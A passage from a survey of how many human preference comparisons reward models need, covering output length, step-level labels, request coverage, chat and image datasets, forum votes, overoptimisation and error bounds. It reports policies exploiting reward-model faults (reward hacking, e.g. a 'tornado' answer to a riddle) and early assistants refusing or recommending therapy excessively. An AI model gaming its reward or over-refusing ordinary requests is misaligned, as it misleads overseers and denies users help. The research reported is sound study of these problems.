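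The reward model was still biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. An earlier reward model, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, could support only moderate training before overoptimisation set in, and its scores eventually ran opposite to people's preferences.

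### Whether length itself raises the number

The number of comparisons needed doesn't consistently rise with output length, although it did between Ziegler's two kinds of task. Stiennon's summaries were capped at 48 tokens, shorter than Ziegler's, but took slightly more comparisons. Ziegler's experiment with a simulated rater used 24-token continuations, as the human experiment did, but needed at least 20,000 labels to pass its stricter test.

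Other differences between the tasks could matter more. The summaries were about three times as long as the continuations, but the source text was about eight times as long or more. Judging a summary's accuracy also requires checking it against the post, while a reader can tell that a continuation is cheerful from the continuation alone. Pretraining had also prepared the model better for style than for summarization. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on text learned to classify sentiment from very few labels, while their own starting policy produced an accurate summary only one time in five.

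Rater disagreement is a weaker explanation, since labellers agreed with each other less on happiness than on Reddit summaries. Long outputs also don't always produce more disagreement, evidently because clear criteria and clear differences between outputs can outweigh length. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when raters always agree. Stiennon's labellers agreed on 72% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.44, on summaries of a few dozen tokens. *Writing-RL* (2025) reports 0.69 for long-form writing, where annotators had clear guidelines. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two people compared whole transcripts of AI agents planning and carrying out tasks, and reached 0.71 to 0.86. They had a rubric for each type of task, and the researchers had deliberately paired a strong transcript with a weaker one, which makes the choice easier.

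Two recent projects varied length more directly, though neither used human labels. For *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) generated answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and planted one factual error or harmful phrase per thousand tokens. The better answer in each pair had correct or harmless passages in the same places. They tested a reward model of the usual kind, which outputs a score, and GPT-4o, which wrote out its choice. GPT-4o did worse as answers grew longer, and worst on errors in the middle. The scoring model did fairly well at all lengths but was better at catching errors near the end. Longer answers contained more planted errors, so the test did not measure how well either model finds a single mistake in a very long text.

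Huang and colleagues then built 30,000 training pairs, with other language models choosing the better answers, and divided them into four groups by length. Scoring models, the usual kind of reward model, reached about the same accuracy on long answers whichever group they trained on. Models that write their verdicts did better after training on longer texts. Scoring models may therefore learn almost as much about long answers from short comparisons, which are quicker to read, as from long ones. The experiment did not vary the number of pairs at each length, so it cannot show how many comparisons a long text requires.

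The length of the *source* had a much larger effect in Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), *LongRM*. They asked four language models to choose between two answers to a question about a document. With documents under 1,000 tokens, one of the models was right almost every time. At 4,000 tokens, all four were right less than 50% of the time, and model size made little difference. The models often broke the required answer format on long inputs, so some of these failures were formatting errors rather than wrong preferences. Automatic measures such as ROUGE also determined which choices counted as correct. Training on examples labelled by other models raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 31.3 to 43.9, above the 40.9 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's main problem had been using a long document at all, and this training reduced that problem without human comparisons.

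### What a single verdict leaves out

A comparison of two long reports still yields at most one bit, but a longer output has more places where the deciding fault could be. The problem occurs even with short summaries. Stiennon's labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post by a bride who was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. The first mentioned her trouble with the bridal party but wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses. The second was accurate but left out most of the situation. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second, but we can't tell from any single vote whether coverage or accuracy decided it.

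Given enough varied examples, a learner can still work out the value of each part. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that whole-output verdicts carry no inherent statistical disadvantage if the recorded data cover the behaviour the learner has to evaluate. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that whole-run scores still require more data. For a run of $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1, they calculate how many recorded runs a learner needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total. That number grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with a score for every step and as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ with one score for the whole run.

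A shortfall of one point matters less when the run is long, so it is fairer to hold the shortfall at a fixed share of the maximum, $\varepsilon = \delta H$. The number of runs needed then grows as $H/\delta^2$ with step scores and $H^2/\delta^2$ with overall scores, so doubling the length doubles the first number and quadruples the second. Ren and Xie prove an upper bound with the same dependence on length for pairwise comparisons, treating the constants of the Bradley–Terry model as fixed. Their hardest case has only two choices at each step and no uncertainty about what each choice leads to, so the extra factor of $H$ comes entirely from combining $H$ scores into one.

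Learning takes far more judgments when an output succeeds only if every step is right, as in a proof. Almost all recorded attempts then fail, and a failure doesn't show which step went wrong. In Ren and Xie's worst case, a learner facing a task of $H$ steps needs at least $2^{H-2}$ labelled runs to get an average success rate within one eighth of the best possible. That is 256 runs for ten steps and 262,144 for twenty. A pretrained model that already gets most steps right can learn much more easily, because it succeeds often enough for its failures to be informative.

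*MUSIC* (2025) observes that the two conversations in a multi-turn preference pair often differ only in the final turn. Labels on such pairs provide almost no information about how to conduct a conversation, however long the shared opening was. To address this, *MUSIC* cuts existing conversations at a random turn and generates continuations that differ over several turns. *InterMT* (2025) uses human judgments of both individual turns and whole conversations.

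For AI agents that operate a computer, one verdict can also require several readers. In *OSReward* (2026), people judged recorded runs made up of screenshots, the agent's reasoning and its actions, and gave each run only a pass or a fail. If they did not all agree, two senior reviewers went through the run together and settled the verdict.

### Judging parts and steps

People who read a long output have usually noticed which parts were good or bad, so asking them to mark those parts may add little work. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators on pairs of long answers about documents. Annotators took 419 seconds to choose the better answer, and 455 seconds (9% longer) when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at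 a time, and the text before and after each rewrite became a training pair.

In human evaluations, the policy trained on these rewrites scored 1,634 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, against 1,465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. That gap corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, but the evaluation was small and the 95% interval ran from 4 to 247 points. When the researchers cut the rewrites from 1,303 to 277, the same number as the ordinary comparisons, the policy still scored 1,620, so most of the advantage did not come from having more pairs. It is much clearer what made one version better when the two differ in only a single passage.

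Judging parts can also make raters more consistent. *LongEval* (2023) had people rate whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. When they judged each clause instead of larger units, the standard deviation between raters' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8. If raters' errors were independent, getting the same consistency from the coarser ratings would require averaging about seven of them. Judging only half the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order, so raters need not judge every clause.

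In the largest experiment on judging individual steps, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They made 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions, or about eleven per solution. Training used the marks only up to the first mistake. Compared with a verdict on the whole solution, these marks add only the location of the first error, if there is one. When that error is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, its location provides 3.3 bits of information. Lightman and colleagues argue that locating it takes the labeller no extra work when there is no answer key, because proving a solution wrong means finding a mistake in it.

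On recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers. The two models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a controlled comparison in which the large step-trained model stood in for human raters and labeled the training data for smaller models. When trained on the same solutions, the smaller models did better with step labels than with whole-solution labels at every amount of data, from one to 200 solutions per problem.

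The advantage depends on how hard the task is. On grade-school word problems, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that reward models trained only on final answers learned to approximate step-by-step feedback, and both approaches led to similar final performance. Lightman and colleagues used competition problems, but also a stronger model and much more human feedback, so difficulty is a likely reason for their different result but not the only one. Pretraining can also reduce the number of step labels needed. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained a model to write out its check of each step. Using 8,000 step labels on synthetic data, the model outperformed scoring models trained on orders of magnitude more labels.

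Step labels work best for faults that occur at a specific point in the text. Mathematicians can usually agree on where a proof first goes wrong, but CH-Wang's annotators showed almost no agreement on which passages to mark, even though their overall choices agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.47). The researchers did not treat this as error, since nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything. An omission has no location in the text, so annotators can identify it only by judging the whole answer. Poor coverage was one of the main faults in Stiennon's summaries. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) improved agreement on long answers by telling annotators to look for major omissions as well as major errors.

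## How wide the range of requests is, in chat and image generation

The reward model for a chat assistant has to judge answers to anything people type, whereas most of the reward models described so far had to judge one kind of output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which preceded ChatGPT, and gives the mix of requests customers had sent. Generating text, such as a short story, accounted for 45.6% of these requests, answering open questions for 12.4% and brainstorming for 11.2%. Summarisation, for which Stiennon and colleagues had used about 64,000 comparisons, accounted for 4.2%.

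Different requests call for different qualities. Brainstorming should produce varied ideas, a passage extracted from a document should match it exactly, and an assistant should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The number of comparisons a reward model needs to learn ten kinds of request depends on how much of what it learns from one kind applies to the others. It could range from the number needed for one kind, if everything applies, to ten times that number, if nothing does.

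Rare types of request also raise the number of judgments needed. Extraction accounted for 1.9% of InstructGPT's requests, so a team that labelled requests as they arrived would need to label about 53,000 to cover 1,000 extractions. It could avoid most of this labelling by seeking out rare requests, if it knew which kinds to look for.

### Labels that mislead on other requests

The clearest failure of transfer comes from Anthropic's first large data set, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and compared two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at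 judging harmlessness, and vice versa.

A reward model that scored below chance on harm had learned to prefer the worse reply, presumably because helpfulness labels favour doing what the user asks, and the better reply to a harmful request usually doesn't do that. More helpfulness comparisons would only strengthen the error. Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harm comparisons corrected it, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Not all tasks conflict in this way, since adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not reduce accuracy on either summaries or conversations.

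For the harmlessness labels, workers picked the more harmful reply, so the model could learn what to avoid from the data but had few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal was easy to learn and already scored near the top. Early policies became so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests. For future data, they proposed asking workers to pick the best reply, since more labels of the existing kind would not have supplied the missing examples.

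Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports how often each agreed with raters on both. On helpfulness, the helpfulness model agreed 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety, the safety model agreed 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Training on helpfulness labels therefore transferred to safety far better than the reverse.

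These averages include many pairs that raters found almost equal. Each model's lead on its own quality grew when raters had marked one answer as significantly better. On helpfulness, the helpfulness model scored 80.7% and the safety model 64.6%. On safety, the safety model scored 94.3% and the helpfulness model 89.9%. Each model had also trained on some of the other's comparisons, so labels for one quality alone would probably have transferred less well to the other than these figures suggest.

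### How many labels the main chat projects collected

Early totals are harder to compare than they look, because projects counted different things.

| Data set | Size | Who or what supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | About 40 contractors |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022) | 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 2.9 million comparisons | Meta's annotators for 1.4 million, public data for the rest |
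| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs, 3 to 5 judgments each | Over 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs, 4 judgments each | Two experts and two crowdworkers per pair |

The InstructGPT comparison data contained 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total. But these pairs overlap, because a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already implied that A is above C. A full ranking of nine answers contains at most 18.5 bits of information, no more than 19 perfectly informative comparisons would provide. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. If the prompts had the same mix as customers' requests, only about 1,400 of them asked for a summary.

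Anthropic's total consists of 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. A typical conversation supplied four, so the set covers roughly 40,000 conversations.

The best-known large total is Llama 2's 2,919,326 labels, of which Meta commissioned just under half. Another 1,038,480 came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The rest included Anthropic's comparisons, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and 33,139 synthetic examples. Meta had its annotators write their own prompts, partly to get as wide a range of requests as possible.

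The accuracy of Meta's reward models was still rising when Meta had used all its data. But part of that data served to keep the reward models up to date rather than to cover a wider range of requests. Meta collected labels every week because the models could quickly lose accuracy as the policy's answers changed.

Recent open data sets contain fewer pairs and more judgments per pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 18,638 pairs on general requests, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 on science and mathematics. They sampled requests by topic and difficulty, or by language, instead of taking them as they came. At least three people judged each pair, for a total of more than 121,000 judgments. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge the science questions and work experience in software to judge the code. *ResponseRank* (2025)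 uses MultiPref, which has about 42,000 judgments, or about four per pair.

Many teams now combine existing datasets to get the coverage they want. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on four public sources for conversation, mathematics and code. One source pairs working programs with copies that have had bugs added, so the correct version is known without a rater. In other widely used datasets, such as UltraFeedback and the data behind Skywork-Reward-V2, models produced most or all of the labels.

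### Images

Requests to image generators can range as widely as requests to chat assistants, and the sets of human judgments are at least as large. Pick-a-Pic collected choices from people who typed prompts on a website and picked the image they preferred. Its first version has over 500,000 examples, according to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), and its second has a million pairs, according to *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025). *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) lists 798,000 choices in another data set, HPDv2. The successor to HPDv2, described in *HPSv3* (2025), has 1.17 million, with 9 to 19 annotators checking each decision. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) starts from only 7,459 human pairs and uses reward models to create more, but that count excludes the human comparisons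 used to train at least one of those models.

An experiment at Arena, a site where people vote between the outputs of competing models, shows what more votes can add. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5.6 million votes and saved copies along the way. They used each copy to train the image model FLUX.2, and had Google's Gemini compare the results with the original model's images on 1,000 prompts.

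| Human votes behind the reward model | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Going from 10,000 votes to 100,000 added seven points, and increasing that 56-fold added another 3.5. With only 1,000 prompts, the results for 100,000 and 500,000 votes can't be told apart. Each figure comes from one training run. The early copies of the reward model were trained on each vote only once, in a run designed for millions of votes, so a model tuned for 10,000 might have done better.

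All four policies also received reward from another model, which checked whether each image contained what the prompt requested and, where the prompt was strict, whether it had unwanted additions. With these checks, a reward model trained on 10,000 votes produced a win rate of 53.7%. Without them, the reward model trained on all the votes, millions more, produced only 50.7%. The votes still mattered, since a policy trained only to include the requested content won 36.6% of the time. But Ban and colleagues found that votes mostly capture overall appeal and give little information about whether every requested object is present.

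### Changing the size or mix of chat data

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on different amounts of data from four public sets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. More data helped on held-out examples from the same set. Average gains were largest for SafeRLHF, a set about safety, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling. The gain for Stiennon's summaries had been about 1.1 points. For all four sets, the larger reward models gained less from each doubling.

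The results changed when the team used RewardBench, a general test of reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety. Adding more data from the same set often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, Anthropic's data for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's set. A held-out sample from the training set would not have revealed this. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) likewise argues that such a sample tests whether a reward model has learned one source's preferences, and that only data from elsewhere can test whether those preferences are useful for other requests.

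The sets differ in more than the requests they cover. For example, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and the two replies in Anthropic's pairs are often very alike. That similarity probably isn't the main reason for the difference in results, because choosing less similar pairs had little effect on models with a billion parameters or more. The main comparison also used a version of Llama 2 that had already been trained on part of Anthropic's data and so had less to learn from it, although Shen and colleagues found the same pattern with other models. Their experiment shows that a small relevant set can beat a large one, but not how much of the advantage comes from relevance.

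HelpSteer3 allows a closer comparison, because one project collected all four parts under similar guidelines and trained the same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on different combinations of them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested the resulting models on RM-Bench, which includes many pairs in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognise correct answers to difficult questions.

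| Training data | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four parts | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |

Adding the 8,063 pairs in other languages to the English data lowered both scores. When the wrong answer was the longer one, the reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8% if it was trained on English data, but only from 84.7% to 78.3% if it was trained on the other languages. A conventional reward model apparently couldn't reconcile the different habits learned from the two parts. A model that wrote a critique before giving a score handled the mixture better, and did best on JudgeBench when trained on all four parts.

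The code-only model did poorly on the benchmarks' coding questions. On JudgeBench it got 54.8% of them right, while a model trained only on the science pairs got 66.7%. The benchmarks test only whether a program works, but the annotators had also judged comments and style, so labels on the right subject can still fail to capture what a benchmark tests.

Benchmark scores were also a poor predictor of which reward model would train the better assistant. The reward model trained on English data raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0. The one trained on other languages had scored higher on RM-Bench but raised Llama's score only to 69.8. Each assistant was trained on prompts from its own reward model's data, so the prompts may explain part of the gap.

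In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts while keeping the reward model fixed. The policy's performance on mathematics and coding rose quickly and then flattened, even though the reward kept climbing. The experiment added no human labels, so it shows the limits of training against one reward model, but not how much a reward model trained on more human comparisons would improve the policy.

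Their test of reward-model data is relevant to coverage, though it used correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems instead of human preferences. They varied the number of questions, up to 11,000, and the number of solutions to each. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both make 55,000 labelled solutions. For the same total, more questions consistently gave better results. If that holds for human comparisons, a team with a fixed budget should label a few answers to each of many requests. It would also mean that InstructGPT's long rankings were a less efficient use of labels than the number of pairs suggests, though ranking several answers does save reading time.

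### Fifteen million votes from a forum

Nobody has commissioned enough human comparisons to study training on more than a few million, but forums have collected votes for years. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, paired StackExchange answers to the same question that had received different numbers of votes, and treated the one with more votes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the pairs in a single pass and tested them on other data during training.

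The effect of more votes depended on what the test measured. When the test used deliberately flawed answers, such as ones that contained a factual error or were well written but off topic, models of every size kept improving. On questions with a definite right answer, only the largest model improved on every test. The smallest improved on none, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others. On subjective preferences, more votes brought no lasting improvement at any size, whether the labels came from ordinary users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

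Style explains part of this last result. The models relied less on length as they learned from more votes, while ordinary users and GPT-4 often favoured longer answers. After the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, but neither improved with more votes. The remaining disagreement could come from other differences in taste between StackExchange voters and the people who labelled the tests, since more StackExchange votes can't teach a model what those labellers prefer.

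The forum data also show one benefit of having more votes. Early in training, a model picked the right answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With further training, the first figure stayed about the same, while the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of votes. The model learned from a few examples that longer answers tend to be better, but needed millions of votes to learn the exceptions, at least when the votes came in their natural proportions.

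Training on a wider range of subjects did not necessarily make a model better at predicting human preferences. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well on general tests of human preference as one trained on the whole site. On choices made by chatbot users, they scored 62.9% and 62.8%. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from Reddit scored 55.1%, although Reddit covers far more of everyday life. Voters on a mathematics board presumably reward accurate and complete answers, which people also want on other subjects.

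Wang, Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on three much smaller preference sets, with and without the forum training first. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without forum training before each arrow and with forum training after it.

| Fine-tuning set | Chatbot users' choices | Correct code | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8 → 66.7 | 70.5 → 78.8 | 69.4 → 70.3 |
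| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1 → 66.9 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 69.6 → 68.4 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1 → 68.9 | 82.3 → 82.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

Forum training helped most when little other data was available. On code, it added 8.3 points with the smallest set and almost nothing with the largest. With forum training, 7,000 pairs gave better results than 100,000 without it, both on code and on users' choices. The forum votes thus replaced some of the comparisons that a project would otherwise have to buy.

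The three sets differ in source and content, so the rows are not a controlled test of size. The largest set has more than a hundred times as many pairs as the smallest. Without forum training, accuracy on users' choices was only 3.4 points higher with the largest set than with the smallest, and accuracy on harmlessness was nine points lower, so the largest set evidently covered harmlessness less well. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar difference on harmlessness, with 72.7% accuracy for the smallest set and 62.9% for the largest.

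### Coverage and volume

These experiments suggest that the number of distinct qualities a reward model must learn to reward matters more than the number of subjects people ask about. Votes on mathematics answers transferred to general chat because both reward similar qualities. Comparisons of code did not transfer to other tests of code because the benchmarks measured different qualities from the ones raters preferred. When two goals conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do, a reward model needs labels on both, because more labels on one can't replace labels on the other.

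Once a data set covers the right qualities, more data mainly helps the reward model judge exceptions and subtle flaws. These can matter a great deal in training, since a policy will exploit any fault that its reward model fails to penalize. But a team that can identify the exceptions could also collect labels on them directly. Ban's team targeted them with automatic checks, which took even fewer resources.

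None of the large chat projects shows that an assistant needs millions of human comparisons. Meta did not repeat its final training with a tenth of the labels, so nobody knows how much worse Llama 2 would have been. Far fewer comparisons can produce a large gain, as about 32,000 English pairs did for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But Meta had already trained that model as an assistant, and it could handle most requests. A language model without that training might have needed many more pairs.

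No study here added new kinds of request while keeping the number of labels per kind constant, which is necessary to measure how many more labels a wider range of requests needs. As a simpler step, Shen and colleagues suggest that anyone who releases a preference data set report how much the full set improves on a sample of 10% to 25%, using several models. For chat, the report would need separate results for each kind of request, since a larger data set can improve results on code while worsening them on harmlessness.

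## How the benefit of further comparisons shrinks

Each additional comparison usually improves a reward model less than the previous comparison did. Measuring this decline with human labels is expensive, so most of the detailed evidence comes from simulated raters. Researchers treat the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They train smaller reward models on its labels, then use it to score the answers that the smaller models select.

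In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. Below about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data. Larger models generally improved faster but did not start improving much sooner.

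A small data set also means few training steps, which could have caused the slow start. To check, Gao and colleagues trained on 2,000 comparisons four times over, which takes as many steps as training on 8,000 comparisons once. A model that gives both answers a 50% chance has a logistic loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, four passes lowered it to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The three extra passes did not improve the gold scores of the selected answers, so the slow start came from too few comparisons rather than too few steps. Even 8,000 comparisons were early on this curve, since a loss of 0.655 corresponds to a typical probability of only 52% for the answer that the gold model preferred.

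Gao and colleagues were unsure whether the threshold is the same for all model sizes. They suggested that this result might be an artefact of their setup, and other findings inside OpenAI contradicted it.

### Whether current models need 2,000 comparisons

Gao's reward models started from GPT-3 models, and newer base models seem to start learning sooner. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models based on Qwen3, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 simulated labels. They used ten amounts of data, spaced so that about three were at or below 2,000 labels. For the smallest model, a steadily rising curve fitted all ten points closely, which suggests little or no flat stretch at the start. The first 600 comparisons came from only two prompts and made up a single training step.

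Some evidence from human labels also suggests an earlier start. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, compared two ways of fitting a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B. One was consistently more accurate at every sample size, including 800 comparisons, so they could not both have been guessing. *GFRIEND* (2025) used about 3,000 samples from a public set of 80,000, and its reward model sometimes matched public models trained on full data sets. The study in which a small classifier became useful after about 100 labels is further evidence. Better pretraining is the likely reason for the earlier start, but this is unproven because none of these experiments repeats Gao's with only the base model changed.

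The number of judgments needed also depends on which pairs are compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, trained one scoring layer on top of a fixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used another reward model as the rater. Some of their training pairs were two random answers to a prompt. Others paired the best of 16 answers with a random one of the remaining 15. The trained model was as accurate after 2,048 best-of-16 pairs as after 8,192 random pairs. The researchers attribute this to wider gaps in quality, which make each pair more informative.

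With human raters, that saving could turn into a loss. Finding the best of 16 texts in a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would take about 30,700 judgments. The paper's figure of four comparisons is actually the number of rounds. The method can save human time only where a person can pick the best of 16 quickly, as may be possible with images.

### Overoptimisation

Even a reward model that has learned something overrates some answers, and a policy trained against it will learn to produce them. In one of Gao's tests, a policy answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" thousands of times, and a reward model with 12 million parameters was used to select the highest-scoring answer.

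| Answers to choose from | Favourite answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Scores on single questions are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve, in which the gold score rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

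Let $K$ be the KL divergence from the starting policy. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives $K = \ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = \sqrt{K}\,\big(a - b\sqrt{K}\big), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = \sqrt{K}\,\big(a - b\ln\sqrt{K}\big),$$

where the second formula is for reinforcement learning and each method has its own $a$ and $b$. Here $a$ measures how much the policy gains at first, and $b$ how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

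The best-of-$n$ gain peaks at $\sqrt{K} = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $K = 4$, which means choosing from about 150 answers. If more comparisons reduce $b$ to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to $K = 6.25$, or about 1,400 answers. A better reward model therefore improves the best attainable policy and lets training continue longer before it does harm.

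In the experiments, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation for a reward model of fixed size. But $a$ and $b$ changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, so the formulas can't predict the peak from the number of comparisons.

In Gao's reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not substitute for more labels. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the peak, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on training settings. A larger policy did not seem to need a better reward model. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and so gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the two peaked at almost the same $K$.

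Random error in the scores can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose each score is the true value plus independent noise, both following a bell curve, and the true values have three times the variance of the noise. An answer that scores 4 points above average then has a true value 3 points above average, on average. High scores overstate quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. For quality to fall, the reward model has to be wrong in a consistent direction about answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, it can learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. More labels of the same kind average out noise, but they can't correct an error about answers that no rater has seen.

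Overoptimisation still limits training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. During training, they had a language model look for bad behaviours that the reward model seemed to reward and write penalties against them, which allowed longer training and gave better results. The penalties still helped after the team retrained the reward model with labels aimed at the behaviours already found.

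### How fast the errors shrink

Theory can say how quickly a reward model's errors shrink if the true reward has a simple form. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that it is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, like the four hand-made features in the simulated driving experiments. In a language model, the features are the numbers in its last internal layer. Only the weights are unknown, and raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. After $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the predicted score differences, averaged over the labelled pairs, is with high probability at most about

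$$C\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

Doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons needed, and halving the typical error quadruples it. The formula predicts these ratios better than actual counts because $C$ varies widely. Raising the largest score the model allows from 1 to 3 multiplies $C$ by about 19, partly because when raters are nearly certain about a pair, their choice gives little information about how far apart the two scores are.

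A small average error does not guarantee a good policy, because the policy favors the highest-scoring answer, which may be one the labels barely cover. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with only four possible answers in which the policy falls at least 0.1 short of the best reward on average, however many comparisons it has. A cautious method that lowers the scores of poorly covered answers avoids this. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, its shortfall is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the data cover the answers that the best policy would give. No method can improve on that rate in general. Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a rough form of the same caution.

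If the bound is taken at face value, large models should need more labels, since they have more features. Yao and colleagues show why they may not. If only $k$ of the $d$ features affect people's choices, the best achievable squared error is proportional to

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n},$$

even when nobody knows in advance which $k$ they are. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 features. If 100 of them matter, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 302, so the same accuracy would take roughly a seventh as many comparisons as when all 2,048 matter, leaving constants aside. Doubling the total number of features to 4,096 would raise the need by only 23%. Doubling the number that matter to 200 would raise it by 54%.

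Reaching this rate exactly would require trying every possible set of $k$ features, which is impractical. Yao and colleagues instead add a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. This method comes close to the best rate if the features do not overlap too much. On human comparisons, the penalty improved accuracy by at least 3% when the language model was fixed and only the final weights were trained. The improvement was 0.9% when the whole model was trained, perhaps because training could then adapt the model's features to the task.

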